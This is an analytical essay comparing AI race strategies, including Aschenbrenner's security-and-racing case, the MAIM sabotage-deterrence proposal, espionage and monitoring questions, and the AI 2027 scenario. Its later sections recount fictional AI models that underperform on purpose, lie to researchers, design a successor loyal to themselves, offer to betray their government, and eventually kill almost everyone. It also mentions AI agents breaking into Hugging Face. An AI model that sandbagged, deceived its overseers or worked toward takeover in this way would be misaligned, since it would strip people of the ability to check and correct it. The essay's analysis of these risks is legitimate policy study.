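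Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off working at 90% speed than having everything stolen. At that speed, a one-year project takes about 1.3 months longer. If the rival doesn't slow down too, the lead shrinks to 4.7 months, or 4.2 in expectation, which is still better than 3. A two-year project takes 2.7 months longer, and the expected lead falls back to about 3 months. Aschenbrenner can easily justify the slowdown because he assumes that everything leaks instantly without strict security. When theft is only a risk, a burdensome measure has to prevent a lot of theft to be worthwhile.

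The extra 2.4 months in the first calculation do nothing for alignment if the lab uses them to build a more capable model. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem in *The Project*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on government control. He writes that competition could push every American lab to race through the intelligence explosion, and that they would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead". This is one of his reasons for expecting a government project by 2027 or 2028, which would have a single chain of command that could order a delay.

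A government that could order a delay might not do so. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle these decisions competently. He imagines its leaders debating a three-month pause over worrying test results just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) gives historical reasons for doubt. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and Cold War officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. In both cases the Americans were ahead and kept racing. Two cases don't prove that a government can never stop, but they are a poor precedent for a plan that depends on the leader slowing down voluntarily. Aschenbrenner's proposal would do more for alignment if it included a rule, agreed in advance, about when the project must stop and for how long.

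### When a rival justifies racing

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to guard its secrets and also build faster, with far more electricity and larger data centres. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says that freedom would not survive if China's leader, Xi Jinping, got AGI first, and that America therefore cannot simply pause. Whether a rival justifies racing depends on how much racing reduces the chance that the rival wins and how much it adds to the danger at home.

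A second illustration, also with invented numbers, counts the worst outcome, such as permanent loss of control over AI, as a loss of 1. The rival has a 0.4 chance of being first if the home country doesn't race, and a 0.2 chance if it does. The expected loss if the rival wins is 0.475. This follows, for example, if the rival's AI has a 0.25 chance of being disastrously misaligned and a world that the rival safely dominates counts as a loss of 0.3, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475.

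Suppose the home country has a 0.10 chance of disastrous misalignment if it takes its time and 0.25 if it races. Without a race, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.25. With a race, it is 0.2 × 0.475 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.295. Racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2, but it still raises the expected loss because the home country becomes more likely to build a misaligned superintelligence. The expected losses are equal when the home country's risk under racing is about 0.19.

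The rival may also take more risks when it sees the home country speeding up. If its own misalignment risk rises from 0.25 to 0.40, the expected loss from its victory is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58. The expected loss from racing goes up to 0.316, and the break-even risk at home falls to about 0.17.

| Home country's choice | Chance the rival is first | Misalignment risk at home | Cost if the rival is first | Expected loss |
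|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take its time | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Race | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.295 |
| Race, and the rival takes more risks too | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.316 |
| Take its time, with better security | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.213 |

Under the last row's assumptions, security alone lowers the rival's chances somewhat and doesn't change the risk at home. That row has the best result, which suggests one can accept Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs without accepting his case for racing.

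He could reject these numbers in two ways. First, he could argue that domination by an authoritarian state is much worse than 0.3. At 0.6, racing and not racing have the same expected loss of 0.34, and at anything higher, racing is better. He may well put it above 0.6, given his fear of a dictatorship that lasts for billions of years. Second, he could argue that racing early lowers the risk at home, because it produces the lead that allows safety work later. If it cut that risk to 0.05, the expected loss from racing would be only 0.135. But this argument works only if the government uses the lead for safety.

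### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it regards another team's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

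In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains from undercutting the leader only when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without being undercut. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

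This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead is valuable, since a leader that loses half its lead to theft can take only half as much care over safety without falling behind. But enmity matters just as much, and much of his writing seems likely to increase it. If Americans and Chinese each come to believe that the other's victory would be as bad as extinction, the added enmity may cancel out the benefit of better security.

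Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and about their own. This is another reason to keep progress secret, although the missile gap showed that ignorance can also lead a government to overestimate its rival. The model leaves out Aschenbrenner's point that safety work can make a product better, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Where safety work also makes a product more useful, a race does less harm than the model predicts.

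In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything has reason to attack before its rival builds superintelligence. They also argue that a race makes loss of control more likely and threatens liberal democracy.

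They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other won't. Two governments that believed the numbers in the first two rows of the table would face something like a trust dilemma, and would need a way to check on each other more than a way to win the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

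Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that if a lead of a few months could be decisive, a state could sign an agreement, start a secret crash programme and win before anyone responded. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

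An agreement would depend heavily on whether states could detect cheating. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, and a country would struggle to hide one that size. It could more easily hide a better algorithm running in known data centres. An agreement therefore looks much more feasible if it is signed before the intelligence explosion, when progress still needs enormous new facilities, than during it. Waiting for a decisive lead before negotiating could mean missing the period when inspectors would be most useful.

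### Framing AI as a threat to the nation

Deogin's main complaint is that Aschenbrenner asks readers to protect the wrong thing. The complaint draws on Nathan Sears's argument that a national security framing leads great powers to neglect humanity's survival. Sears made this argument in a 2023 doctoral thesis on macrosecuritisation, or securitisation on behalf of groups larger than a state. He studied ten dangers, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. According to Deogin, efforts to protect humanity often failed, but they did better with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and, to some extent, the spread of nuclear weapons.

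The 1946 Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, shows how such an effort can fail. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the plan collapsed. Deogin thinks superintelligence might be easier to negotiate over because nobody has it yet, so no state would have to surrender an advantage.

The historical pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the framing caused the failures. Sears counts an effort as a failure only if states did too little to reduce the danger, so the cases he calls failures turned out badly by definition. Bitter rivalry could also have produced both the nationalist language and the lack of cooperation. The ozone hole was an easier problem, since no country could gain a military advantage by making it larger.

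Deogin also notes that *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The count is fair evidence of Aschenbrenner's emphasis, though it leaves out his long chapter on alignment. Deogin's stronger criticism is that Aschenbrenner's case against a pause is circular. Aschenbrenner rejects indefinite pauses in one sentence, as "clearly not the way", and then presents the race with China as the reason America cannot pause. His argument about secret crash programmes is a real answer to proposals for a treaty, but a much weaker one to proposals for a modest slowdown by a country he believes is years ahead.

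Deogin also argues that if AGI is so expensive that only a government could afford it, then persuading the government to pay would bring the danger closer. A country that never started the project would have much more time. The argument is weaker if private companies can pay, and Aschenbrenner expected them to. In the passages that Axios excerpted, he predicts that each of the big technology companies will be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, the race would go ahead without a Manhattan Project, though a government could still speed it up.

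The objection about war is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines or disabling missiles. A nuclear power that believed this would have a strong reason to strike before its rival finished, and would also be tempted by sabotage short of war. He acknowledges this, and notes that forecasts of AGI around 2027 coincide with forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same connection and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But Aschenbrenner treats this danger mostly as something America has to survive, though the course he recommends would cause some of it. The second illustration also leaves out the danger that racing would add, and including it would make racing look worse.

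### Whether there is a race

Some critics think the race is partly a product of talk about it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter on its rhetoric and reality. *Against Aschenbrenner* explains how such a fiction could come true. Once officials believe their country will not survive unless it is first, they will race even if nobody is competing with them, and other governments will see this and respond. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that the national security state will take over, whether or not people like the idea. Deogin replies that such a prediction, addressed to people with influence, helps bring about what it predicts.

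In the security chapter, Aschenbrenner takes comfort that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet expect AGI to be decisive, and says he doesn't know its intentions. He did not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence in 2024. His case relies on China noticing later, as AI companies earn enormous sums and software engineers begin to lose work to machines. China would see those things even if no American wrote about a race, so rhetoric can hardly be the only cause of its reaction, though it could affect how soon China reacts and how hostile the reaction is.

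He offers more evidence that China could compete than that it has decided to. By 2024, Chinese factories could make chips of the generation that Nvidia used for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which links to the essays, similarly calls China a genuine competitor because of its engineers, energy and access to chips, at least for now.

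There is also some evidence of ambition. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Aschenbrenner quotes the FBI director's claim that China's hacking operation is larger than those of every other major nation combined. Together, these make it reasonable to expect that China will try to steal valuable AI technology. They don't show that it is rushing towards superintelligence at the expense of safety, since a government may want better factories, weapons and surveillance without believing in an intelligence explosion. The Ding case is even weaker evidence of the state's plans because, by Aschenbrenner's account, Ding went on to start his own companies in China.

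The two halves of Aschenbrenner's programme therefore require different amounts of evidence. Better security makes sense if China, or anyone else, is likely to steal from the labs, and he makes a good case that somebody will. Racing makes sense only if China would otherwise have a good chance of building superintelligence first, and the evidence for that is much thinner. If American leaders race because they wrongly believe China is trying to build superintelligence, they will have accepted a higher risk of misalignment unnecessarily.

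### How much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that even a real race would justify lower safety standards. They point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr lived through an arms race with the Soviet Union and still thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks of a new technology, and the public and its representatives should decide which of them to take. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with the ordinary risks of daily life.

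Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both jobs and use the supposed race to excuse it. They also object to comparisons with the atomic bomb, because AI is mostly a tool for supporting decisions and automating work. Aschenbrenner would disagree about what AI will become, but he shares some of their worry about who decides. He thinks it absurd to let the head of a start-up control superintelligence, and he wants elected government, with its courts and checks on power, to take charge.

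Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion, which he expects to feel like fighting a war, with leaders making life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West would see this as the kind of reasoning that lowers standards. Aschenbrenner is probably right that no regulator could write new rules week by week, but a government can set a limit beforehand. In the second illustration, racing stops being worthwhile once the risk at home passes 0.19. Real estimates would be far less precise, and people would dispute them. But a government without a limit would have to choose one during the race, when its officials were most afraid of losing.

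## Superintelligence Strategy: deterring rival projects

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first, behind security that China could not break. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published nine months later in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes instead that no superpower would let a rival finish such a project. It proposes that the great powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which had recently won a large defence contract.

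*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would fire back. Under MAIM, by contrast, the attack comes before the rival has finished its weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

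### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant for superpowers. A state that fears a rival's project could start with covert operations to spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stealing weights as one of the steps. To keep a small act of sabotage from starting a war, they want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

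Nonproliferation mainly targets terrorists, whom nobody can reliably deter. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a commentary published with the strategy, lists physical inspections, ownership records for chips, and 24-hour monitoring of data centres with tamper-evident cameras. Hendrycks thinks the superpowers would cooperate on this for the same reason the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material.

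Competitiveness covers more familiar ways to build national strength, such as AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories that would reduce dependence on Taiwan. It also includes laws that set basic limits on what AI agents may do.

A state could follow all of this without trying to monopolise superintelligence, and Hendrycks opposes an American "AI Manhattan Project" outright. Rivals would easily find its data centres. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries or could not get a security clearance, and the security needed to keep a superpower out would slow American progress. Aschenbrenner accepted much of that slowdown because he thought the lead was worth it. Hendrycks thinks a rival would attack before the United States could benefit from its lead.

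### Where loss of control comes in

Loss of control is one of the two reasons the strategy gives for sabotage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome is more likely.

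The strategists worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Aschenbrenner expected this step to lead to an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible route to losing control, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight. They therefore call it a red line, an activity that should provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't rule out a recursion forever, but they want any future attempt to take place under controlled conditions after long preparation, without a race pushing people to accept more risk.

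In "Superintelligence Strategy", states would address misalignment mainly by stopping each other from starting the most dangerous kind of research. The other parts of the strategy contribute less. The paper's summary presents the technical safeguards it recommends for companies as a way to catch malicious users, but a misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user.

### Spying as a stabiliser

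A state can be deterred from crossing a red line only if its rival would notice. Until inspections exist, noticing depends largely on espionage, which lax security at the labs makes easier. Hendrycks and Khoja list this lax security among the reasons deterrence can work. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models, so on this view lax security lowers the risk of war.

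This is almost the reverse of RAND's approach, which treats every successful theft as a failure of defence. Hendrycks tries to reconcile the two by asking for security that is "terrorist-proof" but not "superpower-proof". He calls SL5 "remarkably daunting" and thinks reaching it matters much less than reaching SL3 or SL4, which he describes as protection against non-state attackers and insiders.

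That description doesn't quite fit RAND's scale, where SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies. A lab that reached SL4 would block much of a rival's routine spying and leave only its top-priority operations. This may suit the strategy, since a superpower that feared for its survival would give the lab top priority. But nobody can set security precisely enough to let in one determined state and keep everyone else out.

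Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies who get in to monitor a project can also steal from it, and that both sides would have strong reasons for secrecy, counterespionage and disinformation. Even good spies might watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are comparatively visible, and miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms.

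### A project its rival can no longer see

Suppose an American lab moves its most capable models into an SL5 facility. Before the move, Chinese intelligence was reading some of the lab's internal messages and knew that people still directed its research. The facility's network has no outside connection, and staff cannot carry anything out. China can still see the building, its power supply and the heat it gives off, but it can't tell whether the lab is using the models inside to serve customers or to design the next ones.

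Accurate espionage can prevent needless attacks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China puts the chance of a recursion at 30% and counts an unstopped recursion as a loss of 1. Sabotage would always stop a recursion, but would bring a loss of 0.2 through retaliation and wider conflict. If China's spies are right 90% of the time, a report of no recursion lowers the chance to about 4.5%, and China waits. A report of a recursion raises it to about 79%, and China attacks. Overall, it attacks about a third of the time. Without spies, the chance stays at 30%, so waiting brings an average loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for sabotage. China therefore attacks every time, although the lab is not running a recursion in 70% of cases.

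But SL5 also keeps out hackers and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to both, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. If a missile strike means a loss of 0.4 for China and waiting means an expected loss of 0.3, China does better to wait. It then leaves the project alone even if a recursion is under way. But an alarming rumour could raise China's estimate of the probability of a recursion above 40%, and China would then launch a strike.

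| What China can do | What China does |
|---|---|
| Spy on the lab and sabotage it cheaply | Attacks only when its spies report a recursion |
| Sabotage it cheaply but not spy | Attacks whether or not there is a recursion |
| Neither spy nor sabotage, only fire missiles | Waits, until its estimate passes 40% |

The lab may have chosen SL5 to keep its own model from escaping, but China could not know that. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and refuses demands for transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. To avoid this inference, a cautious lab would have to let its rivals see what it was doing.

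Inspections could make a lab fairly easy to check even if it is very hard to steal from. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might examine a project's code and report only yes or no on whether it complies with an agreement. An SL5 facility could release one bit at a time without putting terabytes of weights at risk. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and Arnold warns that such tools may not exist until after the dangerous thresholds have been crossed.

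Inspections can make projects visible, but the strategy also relies on projects being vulnerable. Some forms of containment are compatible with that vulnerability. For example, a data centre can strictly limit what leaves it and still depend on power lines and chip suppliers that a rival could cut off. Under a sensible version of the strategy, labs would harden whatever keeps a model contained and accept some exposure elsewhere, but a model may be able to escape through the same weaknesses that let attackers into the network.

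### Whether deterrence restrains misaligned projects

Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason for grave concern if it began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. The red line around recursion therefore applies between allies as well as rivals, which is an advantage over a strategy concerned only with which country wins. Another advantage is that, as one reader commented under Hendrycks's post, governments need only believe that superintelligence is possible, whether or not they accept that alignment is a problem.

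A government that doesn't accept that misalignment is a problem has no reason to distinguish a careful project from a careless one. A rival's spies can perhaps tell whether AI systems are running the research, but they will find it much harder to tell whether those systems are honest, when the developer itself may not know. Sabotage therefore targets the advanced project whether or not its systems are misaligned, and a developer gains no protection from attack by spending heavily on alignment.

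Many misaligned systems would also fall short of the red line. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not conducting a recursion. Deterrence would not stop a model from quietly deceiving its users in ordinary work either. Such cases are left to the developer and its own government, but Superintelligence Strategy advises that government to worry mainly about terrorists and foreign competition.

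Deterrence could give alignment researchers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might delay very advanced AI, though algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed large, easily targeted data centres. They say it could also make misalignment worse, because states would want AI systems that police and defeat their rivals, and training for that purpose could encourage models to seek power. Since governments would probably train models to favour them even without deterrence, the authors can't say whether it would increase or reduce the danger overall.

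Like Aschenbrenner's lead, the extra time helps only if somebody uses it for alignment. But deterrence slows both sides, so neither has to give up its position to do that work. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, racers who could see each other's progress took more risks, but nobody could stop a rival that went too far. Mutual visibility is more likely to help if there is a credible threat of sabotage.

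### A prophecy with interested prophets

The strategy assumes that security agencies will soon play a leading role in AI. Anton Leicht (2025), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, thinks people who treat this as inevitable are helping to bring it about. He uses securitisation more loosely than Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. Once influential people predict such a shift, others rewrite their proposals to suit it. Money and policy follow, and people neglect the question of whether the shift is wise.

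Leicht thinks that several groups have reasons to predict securitisation apart from honest concern. The leading developers could build close government ties and security arrangements that newer companies can't match. Companies that sell AI to the military benefit if customers and investors expect more military spending. Safety advocates want a message that appeals to Republicans, who are reluctant to regulate a commercial technology but might agree to make a strategic one safe and reliable. He also suspects that some people talk about securitisation just to say that AI will be very important.

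The advocates' reason is most relevant to displacement, and the Center for AI Safety's conduct is consistent with it. The Center made its 2023 statement on extinction on behalf of humanity as a whole. Its announcement promoting *Superintelligence Strategy* quotes a supporter who calls the paper the boldest and smartest approach yet to "national security in the age of AI" and mentions American leadership. The announcement also covers the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, so the Center has kept its old concern but now puts national security first.

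A LessWrong moderator with substantial criticisms of *Superintelligence Strategy* still praised it for explaining dangerous AI to national security officials. The moderator also complained that, like *Situational Awareness*, it presented outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, similarly found it unclear whether the paper was predicting sabotage or recommending it.

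The bargain may fail if officials accept the security argument and ignore the rest. Leicht expects secrecy to weaken democratic oversight and the influence of outside experts, and military competition to encourage cutting corners on safety. He also thinks securitisation is practically irreversible, because agencies and contractors will defend what they have gained. If he is right, safety advocates who promoted the security framing will not be able to reverse its effects.

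Hendrycks and Khoja answered several other critics in September 2025, and some of their answers apply to Leicht's argument too. They say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that many American analysts already understand the stakes. They add that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. If they are right, public essays did little to make the agencies interested.

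"Superintelligence Strategy" also says that norms "should shift" towards accepting sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with reading it as only a forecast. Deterrence needs that shift because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works only if the leading states already believe in it. The prediction therefore has to be partly self-fulfilling to come true. Leicht's objection still applies to the claims that deterrence does not need, such as the claim that the military must take over AI development.

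### Was the United States securitising AI?

Leicht argued in March 2025 that the US government mostly wasn't treating AI as a military priority yet. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and he saw no sign of the Pentagon hiring major researchers or buying chips in huge numbers. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht also thought that private money and competition were working too well for the government to want to interfere, though he accepted that an external shock could change this.

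Official language changed first, and by July 2025 the administration had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which called an American victory "imperative". But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found no real race to AGI that summer, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had openly available weights. By Leicht's own definition, his claim therefore held for at least a few months, even as the rhetoric he disliked spread.

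It is a poor guide to the period since federal action increased in 2026. That increase doesn't prove his theory about prophecies either, because both he and the people he criticised could have expected more government involvement if AI became more capable. The Hugging Face break-in was also the kind of external shock he had said might overcome the barriers, and it gave officials a reason unrelated to China, or to anyone's predictions about it, to treat AI as a security matter.

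## AI 2027: a scenario in which theft leads to a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence, in a story where deterrence fails and China steals an American model. Five forecasters published it in April 2025, a month after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped several drafts. The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Romeo Dean, one of the five, explained the assumptions about theft and hacking in a supplement.

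### How China gets the weights

In early 2026, OpenBrain is at RAND's SL2. Its security staff are capable, but the company mostly won't let them do anything that slows research. By the middle of the year, it has reached SL3. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights perhaps once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

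Chinese spies wait to steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped. When the company briefs the government in February, officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability. The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon, but they come too late to prevent the theft. The spies use an employee's access to copy the model out in pieces, in under two hours. SL3 security is meant to stop corrupt insiders, but not those backed by a leading state.

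An older OpenBrain model, used to monitor network traffic, detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. In the scenario's appendix, the thieves fool or disable live monitoring, so the alarm presumably comes too late to stop the theft.

The government then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, whose first priority is to prevent another theft. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. None of these responses concerns misalignment.

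The evidence for these steps is uneven. Dean (2025) reports in *Security Forecast* that 21 of 27 people polled at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people do, but the agreement is still strong.

The government's prompt response is less well supported. Ten participants in a later session put the chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft within a month at about 47%, and the chance that it would then urgently raise security to SL5 within six months at about 33%. The chance of both is roughly 15%. Dean adjusted the first figure upwards and allowed 12 months for the second step, so the government in the scenario doesn't have to act quite that fast, but it does have to be more alert than his experts expected.

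### A two-month lead and a suspect model

By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind. It works at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. The stolen weights helped it catch up, but so did spies who passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The government catches the last of them only by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. Dean estimates that stealing secrets means moving about a million times less data than stealing weights, though his figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes a month make the ratio about two billion.

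In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal computations suggest that it is often occupied with deception and AI takeover while doing unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but they object that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

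A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The leak causes an uproar, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee hears the same arguments and has to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

The stolen model, Agent-2, does little harm itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as "mostly aligned", and DeepCent uses it to speed up research. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, summarizes the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: China steals the weights and stays nearly level, and there is an arms race. As in Aschenbrenner's argument about leads, the theft does harm mainly by making the Americans less willing to slow down. A company six months ahead might accept a delay as a precaution, but with China so close, the committee sees a delay as letting China win.

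### The same theft with two endings

AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge at the committee's vote. The theft, the two-month gap and the evidence against Agent-4 are the same in both.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Quick fixes hide the warning signs, and it designs a successor loyal to itself | Researchers restrict it, catch it lying and shut it down |
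| Lead over DeepCent | Three months by November 2027 | Gone by December 2027, partly regained by February 2028 |
| Dealings with China | The US refuses a pause; the AIs later arrange a sham treaty | No deal until July 2028, when the AIs negotiate one |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control, but a small committee holds enormous power |

The slowdown erases OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in readable English and so cannot easily hide a plot. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, that is about as capable as Agent-4 was three months earlier, in October. OpenBrain's lead was only two months, so DeepCent draws level. If OpenBrain had still had its six-month lead of mid-2026, it could probably have stayed ahead.

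It recovers because the President shuts down the five next-best American projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Even in a scenario built around a theft, then, better security was not the only way to make a pause possible.

The Chinese side has no such reserve. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that merely seems likely to work. The method fails, and the resulting model, DeepCent-2, later offers to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. Pressure to race thus produces a misaligned model in both endings, and in the slowdown ending the country that is behind builds it.

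### If security had held

AI 2027 doesn't include a version in which the theft fails, so readers have to infer Kokotajlo and colleagues' view of that case from how the characters behave when they are less afraid of China. That behavior mostly suggests that OpenBrain would still rush. Well before the theft, it sets out to win two races, one with China and one with its American competitors, which are three to nine months behind. It also holds back its security staff to move faster.

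The Americans also refuse to slow down when their lead grows. In the race ending, DeepCent slips to three months behind, and China's leader, who has seen a frightening case that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pulls ahead again in early 2028, and the President chooses outright victory over a compromise. Two months later, some people beg for more time to check the next model, Safer-4, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

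Better security could still have changed the vote, because only two members need to change sides to get from one ending to the other. Without the theft, the members who wanted to continue would have lost one of their two main arguments, leaving only the claim that the evidence was inconclusive. That would plausibly have changed two members' votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues probably think that theft increases the pressure to race at a critical moment, but that much of the pressure would have existed anyway.

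### How security helps and hinders the search for misalignment

Some of the story's security measures help people find problems with the models. Because OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house, its safety team can worry less about misuse by customers and concentrate on whether the model has developed the wrong goals. In August, the company and the government agree on a system for the emergency shutdown of any data centre where someone detects something suspicious.

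The most useful measure is a kind of compartmentalisation applied to the AI. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory that all the copies of Agent-4 share. Researchers then isolate versions of the model saved in different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other, which gives the researchers the proof they lacked in September.

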